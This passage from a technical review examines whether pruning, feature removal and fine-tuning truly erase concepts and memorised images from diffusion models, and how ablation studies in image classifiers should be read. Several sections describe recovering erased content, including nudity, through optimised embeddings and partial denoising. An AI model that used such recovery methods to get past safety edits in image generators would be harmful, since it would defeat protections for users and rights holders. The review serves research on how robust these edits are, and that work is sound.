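Here, ε is the noise the masked network predicts for the noisy picture *x*, prompt *c* and step *t*, and θ is the original weights. The target *y* is the prediction the researchers want instead. To erase the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, for example, *y* can be the network's prediction for "a cute little cat". At the end, they keep the weights whose *M* is above 0.5 and delete the rest.

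They report that pruning improved resistance to adversarial prompts by nearly 40% for nudity and 30% for artistic styles. This supports their claim that deleting weights is harder to reverse with a clever prompt than fine-tuning them. It is weaker evidence about where the model stored the concept, because a mask could reach the target either by removing the features of Grumpy Cat's face or by breaking the connection between the name and the face, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

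### Switching off "Van Gogh" and "dog" neurons

In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) developed TRuST, a fine-tuning method for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tested whether the neurons they had identified were exclusively responsible for a concept, to see if they could zero those neurons instead of fine-tuning.

They searched the matrices that produce *Q*, *K* and *V* in cross-attention. For each concept, they generated pictures, computed the CLIP score between picture and prompt, and measured how steeply the score would change with each parameter. They selected parameters whose slope, ignoring its sign, was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

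The search found 23 neurons for "Van Gogh". When Mansi and colleagues set the activations of those neurons to zero, the pictures lost Van Gogh's style, but pictures of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic man, also got worse. The search found 14 neurons for "dog", but the model could still draw dogs after the researchers zeroed all 14.

Mansi and colleagues attribute the first result to multiplexing, meaning that the 23 neurons also carried information about other concepts. They explain the second by saying that the 14 neurons held only some of the information about dogs, with the rest spread across the entire network. In their view, zeroing neurons can remove a subtle artistic style but is unsuitable for removing a concrete object.

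The Van Gogh neurons were influential but not selective, and the dog neurons were incomplete. The evidence consists of example pictures without counts, so it is unclear how often the style vanished or how badly other pictures were affected. There is also no control that zeroes 23 random neurons, which would show whether the style was simply easier to damage. It might be, because Van Gogh's style depends on fine brushwork that almost any disturbance of cross-attention could smooth away, while a slightly distorted dog is still recognisable.

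The model could still draw a dog without those 14 neurons, but this does not show that the information was spread throughout the network. The rest of it could be in another few dozen neurons just below the threshold. A slope also poorly predicts the effect of a large change, because it measures the effect of a slight adjustment to the intact network. If other parameters can do the same job, removing those with the steepest slopes may change very little.

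It is also unclear how much of the network these numbers represent. Mansi and colleagues define a concept neuron as a single parameter, but the matrices contain millions of parameters, and a threshold of two standard deviations would normally select many thousands. The researchers also plot slopes averaged over attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer. If they counted heads or something similar as neurons, the 14 dog neurons include many weights.

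Chavhan and colleagues deleted far more than 14 weights to remove the English springer, and their test was easier to pass, so their success may not contradict the claim that pruning cannot remove concrete objects. They counted a springer as erased if a classifier assigned the picture to any other class, so a picture of a different breed would have passed. Mansi and colleagues wanted the model to stop drawing dogs of any kind.

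### A set of neurons that keeps changing

TRuST fine-tunes only the parameters that the search selects, and it repeats the search after every update because Mansi and colleagues found that the selected set changed at each step. They found the same with SalUn, an earlier method that selects weights once and then trains only those. A list of important neurons made at the start therefore soon goes out of date.

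Redundancy could explain this. As training weakens the main route to a concept, the network relies more on other routes, so their parameters become important. In the Space Invaders network, a part's importance also depended on which other parts were working. But some of the change could be noise, because each search depends on the particular pictures generated. Running the search twice without changing any weights would show how much the set varies by chance.

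Repeating the search at every step cut the number of steps SalUn needed to erase a concept from 1,300 to 900. TRuST needed 60 steps with one of its training objectives and 100 with the other. Most of TRuST's advantage therefore probably came from something else, such as using CLIP scores to choose the parameters.

With the more aggressive objective, the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity fell from 17.9% to 0.11%, while the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.95. To limit damage to other concepts, the training also required the model to keep correctly predicting pictures of 80 of them. Without this requirement, removing the dog concept also damaged the cat concept, although mountains and rocks seemed unaffected.

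### Removing features found by sparse autoencoders

If units carry several concepts, a researcher can look for better parts to remove. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a feature, and the hope is that each feature represents one thing. To remove some features, one subtracts their contributions:

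*h*′ = *h* − Σ *zᵢwᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *wᵢ* is its direction. In the earlier two-unit layer, with trees along (1, 1) and domes along (1, −1), an autoencoder that had learned both directions could remove the trees and leave the domes.

The best-known erasure method of this kind is SAeUron, which Cywiński and Deja introduced in 2025. Two later comparisons disagree about how much it harms other content. Mansi and colleagues found that SAeUron reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.9% to 2.4%, while the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.89. Li and colleagues found that it erased all six of their test concepts from every picture, but the CLIP score fell from 25.75 to about 14. When they used it to erase Van Gogh's style, five unrelated objects also disappeared from every picture.

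Both groups compared SAeUron with their own methods. The concepts and settings differed, but such a large gap suggests that one of the comparisons was flawed, perhaps because an edit was far too strong. Until someone reconciles the results, they can't show whether removing features is more selective than zeroing units.

*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) claims that an edit needs only one or a handful of neurons, the boldest claim of this kind. In *OrthoEraser*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare that method with their own on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also adopt the earlier paper's way of ranking autoencoder features, multiplying how often a feature is active by its average strength. They select the features for which this product rises most when a prompt contains sexual content.

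Shi and colleagues then look for "coupled neurons", harmless features that would change if the selected ones were removed. They subtract the selected features, run the autoencoder again on the result, and note which other features changed most. They protect these coupled features by projecting their directions out of the planned edit. For example, if the selected features contribute (3, 4) and a coupled feature points along (0, 1), the protected edit subtracts only (3, 0). Activations of (5, 6) would then become (2, 6), instead of the (2, 2) they would become without protection.

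The table shows how many exposed body parts a detector found in images generated from I2P prompts, along with measures of ordinary image quality.

| Edit | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| ESD | 121 | 30.90 | 16.88 |
| UCE | 186 | 29.92 | 22.87 |
| *A Single Neuron Works* | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Random features | 598 | not given | not given |
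| Coupled features only | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

The random control shows that the choice of features mattered. Strengthening the selected features instead of removing them raised the count to 691, which is further evidence that they influence nudity. The method was less successful with violence, which fell from 40.1% of pictures to 15.6%. *A Single Neuron Works* reached 17.7%, and RECE, an older method, did better than both with 14.2%.

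The evidence that protecting coupled features preserves quality is less convincing. Shi and colleagues measure FID against the original model's pictures, so a score of 1.15 means ordinary pictures hardly changed. But the other methods' scores seem to be measured against real photographs, and by that measure the unedited model scored 14.5 in Chavhan and colleagues' tests. If so, the FID scores in the table are not comparable. In a separate comparison, the three figures for suppressing the selected features without protection are identical to those for *A Single Neuron Works*, so this comparison may not test the same features with and without protection.

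Shi and colleagues also multiply the edit by three before subtracting it, because smaller multipliers left some nudity in the pictures. In the example above, this turns (5, 6) into (−4, 6) instead of (2, 6). The edit therefore goes beyond removing features and pushes the activations in the opposite direction, so its success doesn't show that removal alone would be enough.

The edit may be in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 rather than in the network that generates the image. Shi and colleagues chose the layer by how strongly sexual words were linked to the nouns they described, and the autoencoder's dimensions imply that this layer is 768 numbers wide. Both facts fit the text encoder. If so, the edit changes the encoded prompt before the image network receives it, and may leave that network's ability to draw naked bodies intact.

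### Direction and magnitude

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a concept depends more on the direction of a neuron's weights than on their magnitude. It uses "neuron" to mean one column of the matrix that produces the keys or values in cross-attention. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 4) has magnitude 5. Halving the weights to (1.5, 2) changes only the magnitude, while rotating them 90 degrees to (−4, 3) changes only the direction.

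Sun and colleagues tested three changes to these matrices by prompting the model for a cat. Halving all the weights made almost no difference. Rotating every neuron in a layer by the same small amount clearly changed what the model drew. Rotating each neuron separately spoiled the whole picture, which they take as evidence that the angles between neurons matter for general quality. Their erasure method therefore applies a single rotation to all the neurons in a layer, calculated to move an unwanted concept towards a harmless one while leaving other concepts nearly unchanged.

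This is only a small test, on one concept and with example pictures. Halving every weight also keeps the neurons' relative sizes the same, so the test can't show what would happen if one neuron became much weaker than the rest, which is closer to what an ablation does. The shared rotation affects every prompt, so it would probably have changed dogs and houses too.

Deleting individual weights also changes a neuron's direction, so the argument is not really an objection to pruning. Deleting the second weight of (3, 4) gives (3, 0), which reduces the magnitude from 5 to 3 and turns the neuron by about 53 degrees. Zeroing a whole neuron leaves it with no direction. A rotation, however, destroys no information, because the opposite rotation undoes it. If rotating a layer stops the model from drawing a cat, the cat signal is still there, but the later layers can no longer use it.

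### A search modelled on brain imaging

Li and colleagues base their method, CeFlune, on functional brain imaging, which finds the regions involved in a task by comparing brain activity during the task with activity at rest. They treat a prompt such as "parachute" as the task and an empty prompt as rest. Each of their "Unit Neurons" is a whole linear module (a weight matrix with its biases), which is much larger than a neuron in the usual sense.

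For each module, the researchers measure how widely activity is spread over its output and subtract the same measure for its input. They record this difference at every denoising step, average it over 60 random starts, and compare the curves for the two prompts. They select a module if its curves show no statistically significant correlation. For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they selected six of 264 modules, containing 11.17 million weights, about 1% of the model. They then fine-tune the selected modules for 600 steps so that they respond to "parachute" as they used to respond to an empty prompt.

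The selection rule compares "parachute" with an empty prompt, so it could select a module that responds to any object. Comparing "parachute" with "balloon" would be more specific, just as Chavhan and colleagues compared a Van Gogh cat with an ordinary one. The rule could also miss a module that responds strongly to parachutes if its response rises and falls at the same steps as it does for the empty prompt.

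Li and colleagues tested the method on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average share of pictures without the target concept rose from 14.2% to 96.8%, compared with 88.2% for ConceptPrune and 86.0% for ESD. The average CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 25.75 to 24.57, but removing parachutes lowered the score to 19.58.

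Their test of what else disappears along with Van Gogh's style gives a more detailed picture of selectivity.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Van Gogh's style missing | Other styles missing | Other objects missing | CLIP, other styles | CLIP, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 31.54 | 30.38 |
| UCE | 43.5% | 12.8% | 1.1% | 31.10 | 30.58 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 39.2% | 0.9% | 28.44 | 29.07 |
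| CeFlune | 100.0% | 22.8% | 3.0% | 24.93 | 27.38 |

CeFlune removed Van Gogh's style more reliably than ConceptPrune and left more of the other styles recognisable. However, its pictures matched their prompts less well, even for unrelated objects. Li and colleagues describe the other concepts as largely intact, which seems generous given a drop from 31.54 to 24.93. Because the method retrains 11 million weights, its success can't show that the concept was in the six modules. Fine-tuning might make almost any six modules block a signal that arises elsewhere. Repeating the procedure on six random modules of similar size would test this.

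### Tests on diffusion transformers

Newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, replace the convolutional denoising network with a transformer. In Stable Diffusion 3, words and image positions share an attention step, so there is no separate cross-attention to edit. These studies include only two tests of neuron-level removal on such models, and neither is close to a clean ablation.

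| Study | What "neuron" means | What the researchers did | Result on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavhan and colleagues | one feed-forward weight | set it to zero | rivals' adaptation erased the concepts but ruined other pictures |
| Yang and colleagues | one channel | deleted weights through a trained mask | none, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Mansi and colleagues | one cross-attention parameter | zeroed it in a test, fine-tuned it in TRuST | none, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
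| Shi and colleagues | one autoencoder feature | subtracted an adjusted direction | fewer nudity detections on FLUX |
| Li and colleagues | one linear module | fine-tuned it | 96.8% average erasure on Stable Diffusion 3, 93.2% on FLUX |

Li and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3 themselves. It removed the six concepts from 97.75% of pictures on average, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 25.37 to 15.16, compared with 24.83 for CeFlune. The drop may mean that the transformer's feed-forward weights serve more concepts at once, or only that settings suitable for the older model delete too much in the newer one. Trying smaller values of *k* would help distinguish these explanations.

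On FLUX.1 Dev, OrthoEraser reduced the number of nudity detections by 213, and the CLIP score fell by no more than 0.03. This result is more encouraging for selective removal, but Shi and colleagues tested only nudity on this model, and the edit again subtracts a direction instead of switching units off. If the edit acts on FLUX's text encoder, as it probably does in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it leaves the transformer that generates the image unchanged.

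## Tests of whether removed content can still be produced

If an edited model no longer draws a church on request, that failure alone doesn't show whether the edit destroyed what the model needs to draw churches or only cut the connection between the word "church" and the rest of the network.

Researchers bypass the prompt to test whether an edit removed content or only blocked one way of producing it. The image network receives a text embedding, which is the list of vectors that the text encoder makes from the prompt. A researcher can instead give the network any list of vectors, including ones that no sentence would produce. If one of these makes the edited model draw a church, the model can still produce the content, much as the CoinRun agent still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws after the buzzsaw edit.

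It is hard to judge whether a model can still produce a church, because many different pictures count as one. Memorised training images allow a more precise test. Text-to-image models reproduce some training images almost exactly, often because the same image appeared many times in the training data. The researcher knows exactly which image should disappear, and the edited model is very unlikely to produce a copy by chance.

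### Selecting neurons for a single image

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 captions that earlier researchers had linked to copying. Some captions produce verbatim copies, which match the training image whatever the starting noise. Others produce template copies, which repeat the layout but vary details such as the pattern on a phone case.

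The search covered the matrices that produce the values *V* in cross-attention, and each output of a matrix counted as one neuron. Zeroing a neuron stops it from passing information from the prompt to the picture.

Generating a full picture for every candidate neuron would have been slow, so the researchers used an early sign of copying. The network's first denoising step normally depends heavily on the starting noise, but with a memorised prompt it is nearly the same whatever the noise is. They scored the similarity of first steps from different starting noise and treated a score above 0.428 as memorisation. That threshold is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

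They then selected neurons in two stages. The first stage measures how unusual each neuron's activation is for the memorised prompt:

*z* = (*a* − μ) / σ

Here *a* is the neuron's average absolute activation for the prompt, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over ordinary prompts. The researchers zeroed every neuron whose *z* was above 5 or below −5. If the similarity score stayed above the threshold, they lowered the *z* cutoff by 0.25, added the most active neurons in each layer to the set, and tried again.

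In the second stage, the researchers shrank this set by switching its neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, while keeping the rest of the set off. If the score stayed below the threshold, they dropped the restored neurons from the set.

The selection left a median of four neurons for verbatim copies and 21 for template copies. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was enough. Zeroing the selected neurons reduced the median similarity between the verbatim copies and the training images from 0.83 to 0.09, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. The pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before. Image quality for ordinary captions hardly changed even with 750 neurons zeroed.

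These neurons clearly influence copying, but many more may take part in it. Suppose that copying requires neurons A, B and C together. The first stage zeroes all three. Restoring A does not bring the copy back, because B and C are still off, so the second stage drops A from the set. It drops B for the same reason and keeps only C, because zeroing C alone is enough to interrupt copying. Without the second stage, the median was 26.5 neurons for verbatim copies and 674.5 for template copies.

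Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out. They also found that two neurons accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. A neuron involved in copying several podcast covers probably doesn't contain the details of any one of them.

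### Weights that many memorised images share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* for a different kind of locality, in which many memorised images depend on the same small set of weights. They scored the feed-forward weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ConceptPrune's formula, but compared memorised prompts with an empty prompt.

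The researchers drew ten sets of ten memorised prompts and selected weights separately for each set. The selections overlapped heavily, especially in the early and late layers. Pruning any one selection removed about 1% of the feed-forward weights and reduced copying on memorised prompts that had not been used to make it. An existing method that alters the prompt each time someone uses the model reduced copying by a similar amount. Results on Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar.

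Chavhan and colleagues also tested pruning on newly memorized images. They fine-tuned the model on a set of photographs in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. A standard extraction test, which generates many pictures per prompt and looks for near-duplicates, recovered eight of the 100 before pruning and none afterward.

The results on unseen prompts are good evidence that the shared weights influence copying in general. The overlap itself is less informative because the comparison was with an empty prompt. Ten sets of ordinary captions might also select largely the same weights, because those weights respond to any text. The extraction test uses only prompts, so it would miss an image that the model could still produce in another way.

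### Reproducing the images after pruning

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested both pruning methods in *Finding Dori*, using text embeddings other than those of the original prompts. The paper's six authors include all five of NeMo's inventors, so it partly corrects their own work.

In the table below, an image counts as copied if at least one of ten generated pictures scores above 0.7 on a copy-detection measure. "Memorised images" refers to those memorised verbatim.

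| Images and model | Copied from the original prompt | Copied from another embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised images, no pruning | 98% | – |
| Memorised images, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised images, feed-forward pruning | 0% | 72% |
| Ordinary images, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

Pruning stopped most or all of the copying from the original prompts, but the pruned models could still produce most of the images. Of 32 memorised images in Stable Diffusion 2.0, the model reproduced 100% from other embeddings after NeMo and 53% after feed-forward pruning.

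The last row of the table is essential because an embedding can specify a picture that the network does not contain: it has 59,136 numbers, while the compressed picture has only 16,384. Kowalczuk and colleagues reproduced ordinary photographs this way, but needed about ten times the search effort allowed in their main test. With three times the allowed effort, they reproduced 25% of ordinary images, compared with 99% of memorised images after NeMo and 91% after feed-forward pruning.

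The test measures how much easier a memorised image is to reproduce than an ordinary one. With a fifth of the allowed effort, the researchers could reproduce 79% of the memorised images after NeMo, but only 18% after feed-forward pruning. Feed-forward pruning made the images harder to reproduce but did not remove them.

Stronger pruning removed more of the content but worsened image quality for ordinary captions. This table shows the feed-forward method at different pruning strengths. Before pruning, the FID for ordinary captions was 14.44 (lower is better). The first row is from a repeat of the earlier test, which gave almost the same result.

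| Share of weights selected for pruning | Images copied from another embedding | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
| 4% | 17% | 23.07 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

At 10%, the memorised images had almost disappeared, but the model also became worse at drawing what they depicted. When the researchers reworded the captions of the memorised images, the new pictures matched the wording less well and their quality dropped sharply. The model seems to have used the pruned weights for general content too, such as women in the case of a memorised portrait. Some of the fall in copying may be due to general damage, since a model that draws everything badly will also copy badly.

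Repeating NeMo did not prevent the images from being reproduced. In each round, the researchers found new embeddings that reproduced the images, then used NeMo to select more neurons to zero. After five rounds, zeroing the selected neurons blocked every embedding found in those rounds, but new embeddings still reproduced 99% of the images.

### Whether the images are stored locally

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local at all, which is a stronger claim than that pruning missed something. Their first argument is that 100 embeddings that reproduce the same image were scattered even more widely than random embeddings. Each lay close to the random point where its search had begun, so the spread came largely from the choice of starting points. The result does show that the image can be reached from almost anywhere in the embedding space. But many inputs can lead to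 one small part of a network, so this is weak evidence of where the image is stored.

Activations are more relevant. The researchers fixed the starting noise and measured how far apart the activations were at the first denoising step, both for the 100 embeddings of one image and for 100 prompts that each reproduce a different image. The distances were about as large for the single image as for the different images, though somewhat smaller in the feed-forward layers.

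This result was almost inevitable in the layers that NeMo edits. They multiply the embedding by a fixed matrix, so very different embeddings nearly always give different activations. The result in the feed-forward layers is better evidence because those layers process the partly generated image. Even there, an average over thousands of activations could obscure a few neurons that behave the same way every time.

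For the third argument, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran each pruning method on the different embeddings for one image and measured the overlap between the selected weights as intersection over union (IoU).

| | NeMo | Feed-forward pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Layers searched | cross-attention values | feed-forward networks |
| Layers where it selected weights | four of seven | all |
| Overlap between embeddings of one image | about 0.6 in the first layer, above 0.8 in the others | below 0.6 in most layers |

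NeMo's high figures are partly an artefact, because the researchers counted a layer as perfect agreement when NeMo selected nothing in it. For both methods, the overlap between embeddings of one image was about the same as the overlap between prompts for different images. If an image had its own weights, its embeddings should overlap more with each other than with those of other images.

The paper also presents the disagreement between the two methods as evidence against locality. This evidence is weak because NeMo searches only the value layers and the other method searches only the feed-forward layers, so they could not have selected the same weights even if the image were stored in a specific place.

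An overlap somewhat below 0.6 is also far above chance, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an IoU of about 0.005. In both sides' measurements, the feed-forward method selects largely the same weights from one memorised prompt to another. Chavhan and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation is confined to a particular part of the network. Kowalczuk and colleagues found no extra agreement among the selections for a single image, and take that as a sign that it isn't. Both results would also follow if the selected weights were ones that respond strongly to many inputs.

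When Kowalczuk and colleagues selected feed-forward weights separately for each image instead of once for all 500 prompts, other embeddings reproduced 46% of the images rather than 73%. This suggests that some of the relevant weights are specific to individual images.

The 2024 papers mainly tested whether pruning stops copying from ordinary prompts without spoiling other pictures, and *Finding Dori* confirms that it mostly does. The disagreement is about whether pruning removes the content completely. The title of Chavhan and colleagues' paper says the shared subspace can be "located and deleted", but a 72% recovery rate is hard to reconcile with deletion. They do not appear to have published a reply. Kowalczuk and colleagues still regard pruning as a useful first layer of protection against ordinary prompts. They also acknowledge that they studied only the layers where the pruning methods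 work, so a small set that includes other layers remains possible.

### Fine-tuning every weight

As an alternative, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole image network without choosing any neurons. For each memorised image, they first used a pruned model to make substitute pictures with similar content but different details. They then trained the network to produce the substitutes when it received embeddings that had reproduced the original. They replaced these embeddings with new ones as training went on. Training on ordinary captioned pictures at the same time preserved the model's general ability.

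After five passes through the memorised images, other embeddings reproduced only 2% of them, and the FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. After the same procedure, Stable Diffusion 2.0 still reproduced 6%.

The removal was less complete than it appears from these figures. When the researchers doubled the search effort and started from random embeddings, they recovered 29% of the images from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training against embeddings from a longer search reduced this to 5%. Even for the best method in the study, the amount of content that appears to remain therefore depends on how thorough the search is.

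Fine-tuning alone was not enough to remove the memorised images. After ESD, a form of fine-tuning, other embeddings still reproduced 98% of them. After SISS, a method for making a model forget individual training images, they reproduced 39%. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that ESD fails because it trains against a single prompt or slight variations of it, whereas their own method uses many different embeddings.

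The researchers take the success of their method as evidence that memorisation is spread through the network. But although the method could change every weight, it may have worked mainly through a few layers. Restoring the original weights one layer at a time would help to test this. The researchers also found that a lighter form of fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, failed to remove the images. This fits their view, but the lighter method may also have failed because it was too limited in other ways.

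### Erased concepts

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues asked the same question about whole concepts in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). They erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, none of which prunes neurons. They distinguish avoidance, in which the model is steered away from a concept it could still draw, from destruction, in which it becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

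The tests used ordinary prompts and embeddings chosen to bring the concept back. They also included having the unedited model run the first five of a picture's 50 steps before the edited model finished it, and adding extra noise during denoising. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept, and STEREO trains it against inputs that bring the concept back.

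| Test | UCE | ESD | RECE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept, ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Erased concept, chosen embedding | 71.2 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Erased concept, picture already begun | 42.7 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Erased concept, extra noise | 21.9 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompt | 75.0 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

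All five methods seem to work almost perfectly with ordinary prompts, but their results differ on the other tests. UCE, ESD and RECE mostly blocked one way of reaching the concept without removing it. STEREO and gradient ascent came closer to removing it but did much more damage to unrelated concepts. Stronger feed-forward pruning to remove memorised images had the same drawback. General damage can't explain the whole difference, because the model edited by gradient ascent still drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably but almost never the erased one.

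A method that passes one test can fail another. The figure for STEREO rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unedited model drew the first ten steps instead of the first five. Chosen embeddings were the most revealing test overall, but extra noise sometimes brought back a church when chosen embeddings had not. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend several different tests.

They also hid part of a picture of the erased concept and had the edited models fill it in. The classifier detected the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the unedited model. However, it was run on the whole picture, including the part that was never hidden, so these figures are poor evidence that the models could still draw the concept.

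*TINA+* (2026) tested twelve erasure methods and similarly concluded that they often cut the link between text and image without removing the underlying visual knowledge.

A successful recovery is harder to interpret for a concept than for a single image. A model that had lost its representation of churches could still represent towers, arched windows and stone walls, and a suitable embedding might combine these into an image that a classifier labels as a church. Kowalczuk and colleagues could estimate this kind of error by trying to reproduce images that the model had never memorised. The equivalent test for churches would require a model trained without images of churches.

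## What a selective loss implies about where a concept is stored

The inference from an ablation to a location has four steps:

1. Ablating the units U removes the concept *c*.
2. The ablation spares the network's other abilities.
3. Only a part specialised for *c* could cause such a selective loss.
4. So *c* is located in U.

Experiments can test steps 1 and 2 directly, though researchers often establish only weaker versions of them. "Removes" may mean "halves", as with the trees in the church pictures, and "other abilities" may mean only the few that researchers measured. Step 3 is an assumption about how functions are divided within a network. Without it, even a perfectly selective ablation would provide little evidence of where the concept is stored.

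### Damage from the replacement value

Some of what disappears after an ablation may be due to spoofing, the harm done by the replacement value. The method that Li and Janson use to reduce it, optimal ablation, holds the ablated part at the constant that does the least harm:

*a*\* = argmin_*a* E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))]

*M*(*X*) is the network's normal output for an input *X*, *M*(*X*, *a*) is its output with the ablated part held at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. A constant carries no information about the input, so holding the part at any constant removes the same information. If holding it at zero does more harm than holding it at *a*\*, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

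For example, suppose a unit's activation is 4, 5 or 6, equally often, the output equals the activation, and *L* is the squared difference. Holding the unit at 5 gives an average loss of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Holding it at 0 gives (16 + 25 + 36)/3, or about 25.67. Losing the unit's information accounts for only 0.67 of that 25.67, and the other 25 comes from feeding the network a value it never normally receives.

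Mean and resample ablation also cause spoofing. In Li and Janson's test on GPT-2 small, ablating with the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation for the median component. Zeroing did more damage than either mean or resample ablation.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the opposite order in convolutional image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Zeroing channels did significantly less harm than setting them to their averages. This is probably because a ReLU channel normally outputs zero when it detects nothing, as in the CoinRun network, while setting it to its average acts like a weak detection in every image. The language model components that Li and Janson ablated have no such default output.

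Zeroing is therefore not always harsh, but researchers have to check this for each network. One could test the tree units in the church generator by holding each at its average value in pictures without trees and counting the tree pixels again. If far more tree pixels remained than after zeroing, the zeros themselves had caused part of the loss.

### Losses that an average hides

Classifiers are well suited to testing whether an ablation spares other abilities, because researchers can measure accuracy separately for every class. Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to a network than other units do. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

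(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for its top class and 1 for the rest scores 0.8.

The researchers then zeroed units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall loss (its error score) rose on new images. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, selective channels were no more important than the others. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them to understand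 a network may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated this kind of ablation on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, but measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

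An average over many classes hides such losses, and this invented example with 100 classes shows that it can even reverse a ranking.

| | Unit needed by one class | Unit that helps every class a little |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the worst-affected class | 30 points | 1 point |
| Loss in each of the other 99 classes | 0 | 1 point |
| Overall loss | 0.3 points | 1 point |

Zhou and colleagues found that, in the same network, removing more selective units caused smaller overall losses but larger losses in the class each removal affected most. Much of their disagreement with Morcos and colleagues is therefore about which loss to measure.

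The choice of measure doesn't explain everything. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class would lower the average by 5, which would be hard to miss. Training methods may account for some of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations, and found that it makes channels less selective. Zhou and colleagues found that adding it to their network left less class-specific information in each unit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a similar effect. How concentrated a class is may therefore depend on the training method as well as on the class.

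Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. To test this, they changed the training objective to discourage selectivity, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that networks could do without it and sometimes performed better. This is evidence against selective units being essential to good performance, but not against localisation in a network that has developed them, because that network may rely on units that a differently trained one would not have.

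The loss on the worst-affected class can also mislead, because with 365 classes, some will do worse by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by ablating random directions. They rotated the layer's activations at random, zeroed one coordinate and rotated the result back. The worst class losses were smaller for random directions than for units, so chance alone did not explain the units' importance to certain classes.

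### Parts of a ski resort

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues also ran the ski-resort test in reverse. They kept the units in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for the class and removed the rest.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing gives 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
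| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

With only the 20 units, the network kept 88% of its above-chance ability to recognise ski resorts, compared with 11% with only the other 492. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured the effects on different ones, so the results don't simply reflect a choice of units that happened to matter for the test images.

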